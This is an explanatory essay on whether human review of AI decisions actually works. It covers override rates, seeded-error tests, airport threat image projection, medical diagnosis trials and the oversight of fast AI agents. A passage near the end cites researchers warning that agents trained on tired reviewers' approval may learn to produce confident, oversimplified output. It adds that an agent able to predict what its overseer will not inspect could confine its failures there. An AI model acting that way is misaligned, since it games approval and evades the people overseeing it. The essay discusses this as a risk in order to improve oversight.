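A small organisation can buy the vendor's help without giving up control. Its contract can require access to the system's logs, notice before each update and permission to share error reports with other customers. The organisation should keep the final decision on individual cases and be able to switch the software off without the vendor's help. It can test this by switching the software off for a morning to see whether staff can still do the work.

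## How can anyone tell whether a review works?

A bank can hire reviewers, name their deputies and set their deadlines without knowing whether they catch mistakes. It can show an auditor a log straight away, but a typical entry records only that an employee opened a case at 10:02 and clicked "approve" 42 seconds later.

*When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater*, a blog post about personnel software, describes a hypothetical hurried manager who takes 42 seconds to approve an employee's move to a new job. The log records that a human approved the decision, and the entry would look the same if she had spent the 42 seconds thinking hard.

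A more detailed log helps a little. If it stores the system's original output, the documents the reviewer opened and the reviewer's reasons, an auditor can pick out people who approved cases without opening the file. But someone can open a file without reading it, so it's easier for the auditor to detect a nominal review than to confirm a real one. In 2019, according to Data Protection Report, the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show they had genuinely assessed its outputs.

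A reviewer's confidence doesn't prove that a review worked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing an AI coding agent. They ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed defects with no outward sign, so they missed those defects while feeling confident.

### Six measures and their traps

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
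| Time per case | Whether the reviewer had time to read the file | The file may be open while the reviewer does something else |
| Override rate | How often reviewers change the output | The right rate depends on how often the system is wrong |
| Detection rate | The share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch | Someone has to know which outputs were wrong |
| False override rate | The share of right outputs that reviewers spoil | A small rate can still affect many cases |
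| Agreement between reviewers | Whether they apply the same standard | Two people who approve everything agree completely |
| Appeal outcomes | Mistakes that got past the reviewers | Many people with good grounds never appeal |

The average review time can look adequate even when most reviews were rushed. A reviewer who spends 30 minutes on one application and ten seconds on each of the next five averages just over five minutes. An auditor learns more by comparing the fastest tenth of reviews with the time a careful colleague needs for similar cases.

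Two reviewers can also easily reach high agreement by chance. If each overrides one case in 100 at random, they will agree on about 98% of cases but hardly ever override the same one. The informative cases are those where at least one of them overrode the system.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that some people don't appeal because they fear the consequences. It recommends checking whether people can find and use the procedure, and whether a different person really looks at the case again. Appeals also reveal only wrongful refusals, because hardly anyone appeals after getting a loan they should have been refused.

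### Three reviews with a 1% override rate

Suppose three banks each process 1,000 applications, and reviewers at each bank override ten of them.

| Bank | Wrong outputs before review | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent system, perfect reviewers | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewers | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
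| Poor system, reviewers who override every hundredth case unread | 100 | 1 | 9 | 108 |

The override rate is 1% at all three banks, so the auditor can't use it to tell them apart. It becomes useful when compared with an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI systems that build and test software, recommends that comparison. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers override 1% of all cases, they can't be catching more than a tenth of its errors.

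Comparing the override rate with the system's error rate is less useful for showing that a review works than for showing that it fails. Reviewers who override 10% of outputs from a system that is wrong 10% of the time may be catching every error, or they may be overriding correct outputs and missing errors.

### What review adds and what it spoils

To find out whether review makes decisions more accurate, an organisation needs three numbers: the system's error rate (e), the reviewers' detection rate (h) and their false override rate (f). If reviewers correct every error they catch, then:

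change in accuracy = e × h − (1 − e) × f

Review lowers the error rate by the share of all cases that reviewers correct, minus the share that they change from right to wrong. Suppose the system is wrong in 10% of cases, and reviewers correct half of its errors but wrongly change 3% of its right outputs. Out of 1,000 cases, reviewers correct 50 of the 100 that start out wrong and introduce errors in 27 of the 900 that start out right. That leaves 77 wrong decisions, so the error rate falls from 10% to 7.7%.

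A manager told only that the reviewers catch half of all errors would probably expect a final error rate of 5%. The actual rate is higher because the reviewers also wrongly override 3% of correct decisions. Although this rate seems low, it applies to nine times as many cases. At a false override rate of about 5.6%, the reviewers would spoil as many decisions as they corrected.

A reviewer may also catch an error but fail to correct it, for example by replacing a wrong income figure with another wrong one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the American food aid programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that an AI system flags. Reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target for payment errors when reviewers corrected every real error flagged, and 17 when they corrected 60%. If the bank's reviewers properly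 corrected 80% of the errors they caught, they would fix 40 decisions but still turn 27 correct ones into errors, and the error rate would fall only to 8.7%.

The formula counts every mistake equally, but mistakes seldom do equal harm. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so each side of the formula needs to be weighted by harm. In the first example, reviewers correct 50 errors and create 27. Review reduces total harm as long as a false override does less than about 1.85 times the harm of an uncorrected error.

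Breast screening easily meets that condition if the system's errors are missed cancers and a false override means further tests for a healthy woman. But in a welfare office, the same reviewers would do more harm than good if the system's typical error were a small overpayment and a false override stopped a family's food money for a month.

### More suspicious or more skilled?

A manager can raise the detection rate by telling reviewers to be more suspicious, but the reviewers will then also overturn more correct outputs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, separates this change in attitude from a change in skill.

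*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies signal detection theory to people checking AI-assisted work. It defines a reviewer's skill, d′, as z(h) − z(f), where h is the detection rate, f is the false override rate, and z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A reviewer with a detection rate of 50% and a false override rate of 3% scores 0 − (−1.88), or 1.88. Anyone who overrides at random scores zero, because they change right and wrong outputs equally often.

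Suppose the manager's talk makes these reviewers more suspicious but no more skilled. With the same score of 1.88, they could raise their detection rate to 67%, but their false override rate would rise to about 7.5%. Out of 1,000 cases, they would correct 67 errors and introduce 67 new ones, so the review would have no net benefit, even though a report that gave only the detection rate would show an improvement.

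The theory can also be used to work out how suspicious a reviewer should be, though few reviewers could apply the rule exactly. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases, and letting an error through is as harmful as overriding a correct output, a reviewer should override only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a right one. If letting an error through is nine times as harmful, the reviewer should override whenever the evidence points even slightly towards an error.

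A tool's design can move this threshold without anyone deciding to move it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares two ways of presenting an AI system's help, and argues that people can reach the same accuracy with both while making different kinds of mistakes. Expertise in the subject did not prevent this.

### A seeded-error test, step by step

All these calculations need a detection rate, and in ordinary work nobody knows which outputs were wrong. A seeded-error test gets round this by planting errors whose right answers the tester already knows. A bank could run one like this:

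1. The tester collects errors the system has made in the past, and two experts independently confirm the right answer to each.
2. The tester builds fictional applications that contain those errors, along with fictional applications that the system has judged correctly. The correct ones measure false overrides.
3. The bank's technical staff attach a code to every fictional application that reviewers can't see. The code blocks letters, payments and entries in credit records, and keeps the case out of the bank's statistics and the data it uses to retrain the system.
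4. The tester adds the applications to the normal queue at random times over several weeks. Reviewers know that the bank plants cases, but not which ones.
5. The software records whether the reviewer overrode the output, what the final decision was and how long it took.
6. The tester tells reviewers how they did, and checks that every fictional case has left the system.

Fictional applicants are safer to test with than real ones, because if a reviewer missed a wrong refusal planted in a real person's file, the bank might refuse that person a loan. Where a test needs a real file, the bank should hold back the decision until the tester has restored the original output. Even fictional cases take reviewers' time away from real applicants. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends regular "anomaly injections" only where they won't harm individuals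 or the operators' performance.

The bank in the staffing example reviews 231 applications a day. If fictional cases added 2% to the queue, a test with 40 wrong outputs and 40 right ones would take about three and a half working weeks.

Suppose the reviewers catch 24 of the 40 errors. The estimated detection rate is 60%, but with only 40 cases, the 95% interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result) runs from roughly 45% to 74%. With a system error rate of 10% and a false override rate of 3%, the error rate after review could therefore be from about 5.3% to 8.2%. If the reviewers caught 96 of 160 planted errors, the interval would narrow to between 52% and 67%.

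Estimating the false override rate takes even more cases, because the rate applies to the many outputs the system gets right. If reviewers wrongly changed 6 of 200 right outputs, the estimate would be 3%, with an interval from about 1.4% to 6.4%. At 6.4%, false overrides would cancel nearly all the benefit of a 60% detection rate. Forty right outputs are enough to identify a reviewer who overrides far too often, but not to show that review does more good than harm.

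The bank also can't use this test to rank its four reviewers. Each would see only about ten planted errors, so a reviewer who caught eight might just have been luckier than one who caught five. Even a perfect score means little with so few errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the number planted, which turns ten out of ten into about 95%.

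### Checking real cases again

Planted errors test only for the kinds of mistake the tester has thought of. To find other kinds, the organisation can have a second expert re-decide a random sample of finished cases without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision.

Suppose the bank has 400 cases decided again in this way, and the experts conclude that the system was wrong in 40 of them. The original reviewers had corrected 20 of those errors but wrongly changed 11 of the 360 decisions the system got right. Because the log contains the system's original outputs, the bank can work out that the system alone would have made 40 mistakes, compared with 31 after review.

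The reviewers made 20 corrections and 11 new mistakes, a difference that could easily be luck. The bank would need a much larger sample to be confident that its reviewers help at all. The second expert can be wrong too, especially if both experts learned the job from the same handbook. Later events are sometimes a better check, though a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

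An audit sample must include approvals as well as overrides, because any errors the reviewer missed will be among the approvals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements and requiring reviewers to give reasons whether they agree or disagree. The EDPS gives the example of sampling 10% of the decision logs, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

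Asking reviewers for reasons only when they disagree would distort what the auditor wants to measure. *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* describes an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had extracted from company emissions tables. When they had to type in the correct value to report an error, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures.

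The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens proposes regularly giving reviewers cases to decide without seeing the system's answer. These cases can reveal lost skill, and they also help to test whether a review works. If reviewers do better without the system's answer than with it, the problem may be how they use the answer.

### Planted bombs at airports

Airports have run seeded-error tests for decades, using a technique called threat image projection. As security officers check X-ray images of baggage, software occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When an officer reports the threat, the system reveals that it was fictional. The officer then has to examine the image again without it, so the real bag still gets a proper check.

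In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million threat images that 728 officers at one European airport saw over four years, to find out how many images it takes to tell good officers from weaker ones. About 100 per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers and the rest was chance. That is adequate for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

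Officers with higher scores on the projected images were also more likely to find real prohibited items that auditors tried to carry through the checkpoint in covert tests. Officers overall found 79% of these items, a lower rate than for the projected images. So an officer who spots 90% of projected threats will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones.

The test became less informative over time. Average scores rose, perhaps because officers had improved or had seen the same images before, and the differences between officers shrank. By the last six months, the test needed 189 images to reach the reliability that 93 had given at the start. Buser and colleagues advise replacing easy images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. They had no usable figures on false alarms, so nobody could calculate the net effect of these officers' work.

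Some projected threats look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 officers searched images from their own kind of work, about one in six of which had such flaws. A bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray was easier to find, but the overall effect was small. The paper estimates that without badly aligned images, the share of threats missed at the airport would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%.

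Published results for people who review AI decisions are much harder to find. The Dutch authority and the ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, both suggest "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information. The EDPS wants organisations to set targets for error detection and report the results to management. None of these documents gives a detection rate that an organisation has achieved. The ICO's recruitment study also didn't measure how many errors hiring managers missed.

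AI companies could produce such figures from their own work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that they record how severe each defect in AI-generated research work was and whether people found it during review, after review or after release. If reviewers found 30 defects and people found 20 more later, the detection rate was at most 60%, because other defects may never have been found.

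### What an auditor should ask for

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of auditing oversight. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that reviewers have had training and that a stop button exists. Testing whether reviewers catch errors is far more informative, but it takes money and people who know how to run experiments, and the result may not hold for another system or team. They suggest using a checklist first and testing where it leaves doubt. That seems too lenient for decisions that can take away someone's job or home, because an employer whose manager approves every output without checking it could still pass the checklist.

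An auditor could reasonably ask for:

- a log that keeps the system's original output, the evidence the reviewer saw, the final decision and the reasons;
- the distribution of review times and each reviewer's caseload, rather than an average;
- the override rate next to an independent estimate of the system's error rate;
- the results of seeded-error tests, including false overrides, the number of planted cases and who chose them;
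- a blind second review of a random sample that includes approvals;
- the number of people who appealed, how many succeeded and how the organisation told them they could;
- a record of what the organisation changed after a bad result.

The organisation should also write down, before testing, what result it will accept. The ICO expects the test plan to include a target accuracy rate and a tolerance. Langer and colleagues warn that without clear standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. For example, a bank that finds a detection rate of 40% without having set a target will be tempted to decide that 40% is good for this kind of work.

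When an auditor has doubts about a review, the best evidence is a test that the auditor designs, because a company that chooses which errors to plant can choose ones that are easy to catch.

### Gaming the measures

Suppose a director worries about rubber-stamping and orders reviewers to override at least 5% of outputs. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, reviewers who meet the quota on 1,000 cases will make 50 overrides, of which at most ten can be right. They will reverse at least 40 correct decisions, yet the override rate will look better than before. Reviewers can also meet a minimum time per case without reviewing more carefully, by leaving the file open while they answer emails.

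Measurement can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes Polish employment offices where staff could correct an algorithm's profile of a jobseeker. Their handbook said that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them not to make corrections "because the Ministry will check it". Staff rarely corrected a profile. A log meant to prove that people can disagree may stop them from doing so, unless managers make clear that they will check approvals just as closely.

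Catching planted errors is harder to fake than overriding decisions, but reviewers can learn to recognise the planted cases. Some airports reward or penalise officers according to their detection scores, which gives officers a reason to look for signs of a projected image instead of signs of a bomb. In an office, the clues might be an applicant with no previous correspondence or a postcode that the tester uses too often, and one reviewer who notices will probably tell the others. The tester needs a steady supply of new cases, and someone who doesn't know which cases are planted should try to pick them out before the reviewers see them.

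The test may also change what it measures. People find rare targets less often than common ones, so reviewers who know that the bank has added errors to the queue may catch more errors than they would in a normal month. Airports count this as an advantage because the extra vigilance protects real flights. But Buser and colleagues note that officers may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system shows them that it contains no projected threat.

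## What can human review add when the AI is faster or more accurate than the reviewer?

People who choose, staff and test a review assume that a careful person can improve on the system's output. Improving on it becomes harder as systems get better. Reviewers have plenty to correct when a bank's lending software is wrong in one case in ten. If the next version is wrong in one case in a hundred, the same reviewers, working just as carefully, may make the bank's decisions worse.

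### Checking a system that is right 99% of the time

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers who correct half of the errors remove 50. But they also review the 9,900 correct decisions, and if they wrongly change more than 50 of those, or about 0.5%, the decisions end up less accurate than they would have been without review. The table applies the net-effect formula to three systems, assuming that reviewers correct half of the errors in each.

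| System's error rate | Errors in 10,000 outputs | Errors corrected | False override rate at which the benefit disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 5.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 0.05% |

A false override rate of 3% is tolerable with the worst of these systems. But with the system that has a 1% error rate, reviewers would introduce 297 errors while correcting 50, raising the error rate to about 3.5%. Even reviewers who caught every error would do net harm at that false override rate. They would probably catch a smaller share of errors than before, because people miss more of them when they are rare.

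Reviewers could override only when they are very sure. With the best possible confidence threshold, reviewers as skilled as these would change about ten of the 10,000 outputs, correcting six or seven errors and reversing three or four correct decisions. At six minutes a case, the bank would pay for 1,000 hours of work to reduce the number of errors by about three.

The limit is looser when a missed error does more harm than a wrongly changed output. If it does ten times as much, reviewers who catch half the errors can wrongly change up to about 5% of right outputs without doing net harm. A bank could also have a second person confirm each override. If that person accepts 90% of the justified overrides and rejects 90% of the mistaken ones, reviewers who wrongly change 3% of right outputs would correct 45 errors and create 30. But the extra step could discourage reviewers from disagreeing with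 the AI at all.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study, published in *Science* on 22 October, that compared an AI system called MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revise their working diagnosis as results arrive.

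EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a second set of cases, closer to everyday emergency work, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

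This is a large lead, but the study compared the system with physicians working alone. It didn't test physicians reviewing the system's diagnoses or include teams of specialists. The cases were simulations, so nobody knows how patients would have fared. Microsoft plans a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will again compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

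Reviewers can improve the results of a system that is more accurate than they are. MAI-DxO was wrong in 17% of the complex cases, and physicians working alone solved 36% of them. If physicians could also correct 36% of the system's errors, they would improve the results as long as they wrongly changed fewer than about 7% of its right answers. That correction rate may be optimistic, since the cases the system gets wrong are probably hard for physicians too. But recognizing that a proposed diagnosis doesn't fit can be easier than finding the right one.

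In a smaller study of an AI system for lung diseases, doctors did improve on the system's results. *LungDiag* gave 110 patient records to nine respiratory physicians and scored first-choice diagnoses from 0 to 1, using a measure that accounts for both missed and mistaken diagnoses. The best physician scored 0.541 and the system 0.745, but physicians using the system scored 0.834. These physicians specialized in the diseases concerned, unlike the generalists in Microsoft's study.

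### When people and AI decide together

Results like those of *LungDiag* are the exception. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the usual spread of results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

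The outcome depended mainly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others that used the same set-up for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
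| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely recognise a fake hotel review, for example, has little basis for deciding which of the AI's verdicts to reject.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. The update doesn't support reading this as a sign that the losses were fading. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

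AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this update, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The experiments also vary widely, so the averages can't predict how a particular hospital or bank would do. But in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, much as a hiring manager does after seeing an applicant's AI-generated score. An employer who compares reviewed decisions with those of unaided staff will usually see an improvement, and may never find out that the software alone would have done better.

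A stronger AI may also make people worse at reviewing its work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

The 2026 update found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in further experiments, because the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. One such division has been tested on real patients in breast screening.

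### Breast screening with fewer readings

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, and also gave the radiologists decision support. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

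*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, presents the final results. Interval cancers are cancers found between screenings. The table combines figures from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, The ASCO Post and RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
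|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 81% | 74% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the 12% drop in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the AI arrangement was no worse, and it did.

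MASAI is good evidence that a screening programme can reduce human checking without missing more cancers. It is weaker evidence about removing people altogether, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, allows a rough comparison of AI with and without a radiologist. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI with one radiologist found 104% as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 98%. The margins of error overlap, so the radiologist working with the AI may have improved detection slightly or not at all.

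### Agents that act faster than people can read

A radiologist checks one finished output, whereas an AI agent may take hundreds of steps, such as searching files, writing code and sending payments, before anyone sees a result. Suppose an agent takes 600 steps in an hour and each has a 99.9% chance of being right. The chance of at least one mistake is about 45%. If a person needs 20 seconds to check a step, checking them all takes three hours and 20 minutes. The employer can make the agent wait for each check and lose most of its speed, let it continue while the reviewer falls further behind, or have the reviewer approve steps without reading them.

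Mitchell and colleagues argue that this does lasting damage to the reviewer. They start from the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Even experienced developers take shortcuts when they oversee coding agents, treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

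The damage may also affect the agent. Developers often train AI systems on signs of human approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next reviewer even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and don't measure whether it has happened. Their evidence that people lose the skills needed for oversight comes from many kinds of automation, and some of it relies on users' own accounts. The colonoscopy studies suggest that this loss of skill isn't inevitable.

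Developers, in their view, should build agents that:

- have users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation;
- stop for explicit verification before a consequential action;
- work within limits on what they may do without asking;
- present related actions together as one batch;
- run automatic checks on anything that doesn't need judgement.

Employers should give reviewers breaks, rotate them between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They should also plant errors in the agent's output and treat any that a reviewer misses as a reason for rest or retraining. Reviewers shouldn't benefit from approving the output.

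Mitchell and colleagues didn't test these measures together. They admit that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that tracking how quickly people approve things is a form of workplace surveillance. One of the measures, recording a view first, didn't help the physicians in the heart-sound trial. Several of the proposals, such as limits, batches and automatic checks, support reviewers by giving them less to check, which reserves their attention for the few actions that need it.

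### Moving experts to goals, limits and samples

Some executives would have people design the rules rather than take part in individual decisions. TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?* quotes Shadman Zafar, who runs an investment firm, calling human-in-the-loop "the French fries of AI governance", meaning comfort food that lets companies avoid harder design work. Zafar would let AI write the code while people set and verify the boundary conditions and observe how the agents behave.

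A shop could, for example, let an agent pay refunds of up to £100 but never change a customer's bank details. The refund limit applies to every payment, however fast the agent works, and an expert has to decide on it only once. Checking a sample of the agent's actions then shows how often it makes mistakes within its limits.

This approach can miss mistakes in individual cases. An agent that wrongly refuses a £60 refund breaks no rule, so the customer gets help only if the refusal is in the sample and someone reads it in time. The limits also cover only foreseen failures, and Mitchell and colleagues note that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. An expert who only writes rules may also gradually lose touch with the cases those rules apply to.

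### Letting software choose the cases

Reviewers who can't improve a set of 10,000 decisions with 100 errors may still improve a smaller set with a higher share of errors. Suppose a second AI system checks the first one's work and flags 300 decisions, including 70 of the 100 wrong ones. The table shows what the reviewers with the 3% false override rate would achieve under different arrangements, assuming they still correct half the errors they see.

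| Arrangement | Decisions read | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Review of everything | 10,000 | 50 | 297 | 347 |
| Review of 300 random decisions | 300 | 1 or 2 | 9 | About 107 |
| Review of 300 flagged decisions | 300 | 35 | 7 | 72 |

The same reviewers triple the number of errors when they review every decision, but cut it by more than a quarter when they review only the flagged ones. Nearly a quarter of the flagged decisions are wrong, so reviewers also have reason to stay alert. Reviewing the random sample slightly increases the number of errors if reviewers change the decisions in it.

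This depends on how well the second system, or the first system's own confidence, separates right outputs from wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how closely their stated confidence tracked their mistakes. When confidence tracked mistakes more closely, people's final answers were more likely to be more accurate than both the AI's answers and their own first ones.

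Nobody reviews the 30 errors that the second system doesn't flag. These errors may not be random, because two AI systems can make the same mistakes even when different companies built them. If both misread the same kind of foreign payslip, every applicant with one gets an unreviewed decision. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could confine its failures to those areas. The organisation therefore still needs people to review a random sample of unflagged decisions, which brings back some of the work it hoped to save.

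### Automating the decision and allowing appeals

An organisation can also let the system decide and give people a real right to appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer then spends time on cases where somebody has a reason to object, and often has evidence that the system never had. For this to work, people must know that software made the decision, and the reviewer must meet the same five conditions as one who reviews decisions before they take effect.

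Appeals miss most errors, though. Suppose 60 of the 100 wrong decisions are refusals and 40 are approvals. If 5% of those refusals are appealed, as Cigna expected for its bulk denials, the organisation would correct at most three of the 60. Even if half were appealed, it would correct at most 30. Hardly anyone would challenge the 40 wrong approvals.

An appeal also comes after the harm has begun. A customer can wait a few weeks for a higher credit limit, but a driver who loses an account loses income at once, and a patient may not be able to wait at all. Relying on appeals moves the work of checking decisions from the organisation to the people affected, and those with the least time, money or confidence are the least likely to appeal.

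### Reasons other than accuracy

Someone may want a human decision for reasons other than accuracy, even from a person who makes more mistakes than the AI. Tests showing that reviewers make decisions worse may therefore not be enough to justify removing them.

One thing human review can add is accountability. When a decision ruins somebody's business, a person should have to explain it and face the consequences. Lena Smart, an ambassador for a standard on AI agents, told the panel reported by TechTarget that she starts by asking who owns the decision when something goes wrong. Akira Bell, a chief information officer, said that some colleagues wanted her to make AI easy for them and also own the risk. Research on human–AI teams tends to assume that the person is accountable. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a field in which the person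 remains accountable for the final decision and researchers leave full automation aside. But accountability doesn't obviously require someone to read every case, since a director who chose the system, set its limits and can switch it off has more to answer for than a clerk who approved one output.

Human review can also give people a chance to be heard. A driver accused of fraud may want to tell someone what happened, and may reasonably feel wronged if nobody listens, even if the accusation turns out to be true. Listening can also make decisions more accurate. But it takes time and some contact with the person, which most reviewers of software outputs never have.

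According to the argument from dignity, some decisions should be made by someone who can understand what they mean to the person affected. The argument is most persuasive for decisions such as a prison sentence or the removal of a child, and weak for a parking permit. A serious objection is that if a judge wrongly imprisons more people than the software would, those extra people are imprisoned for the sake of everyone else's dignity, and they might well have preferred the software. Error rates alone can't settle how much accuracy a society should give up for dignity, because that is a moral question.

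Human reviewers can also make exceptions to a rule or help change it. Suppose a benefits office stops payments to anyone who misses an appointment, and its software applies this rule perfectly. A claimant who was in hospital that day loses the money, but the software still scores 100% if it is tested only against the existing rule. An official who hears the claimant's explanation can make an exception, and one who hears ten such explanations can ask for a better rule. However, few case reviewers now have the power to change rules, and they would need a way to reach whoever writes them.

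These reasons can all justify keeping people involved with a very accurate system, but only if those people do something. The Cigna doctor who signed 60,000 denials in a month couldn't have explained any of them from memory and heard from none of the patients beforehand. It is hard to see how 1.2 seconds of attention respected a patient's dignity, and signing a batch did nothing to change the list that produced it. Such a nominal reviewer adds no accuracy and serves none of the other purposes. The signature may even undermine those purposes, because a patient who believes a doctor has considered the case has less reason to ask for a real review.
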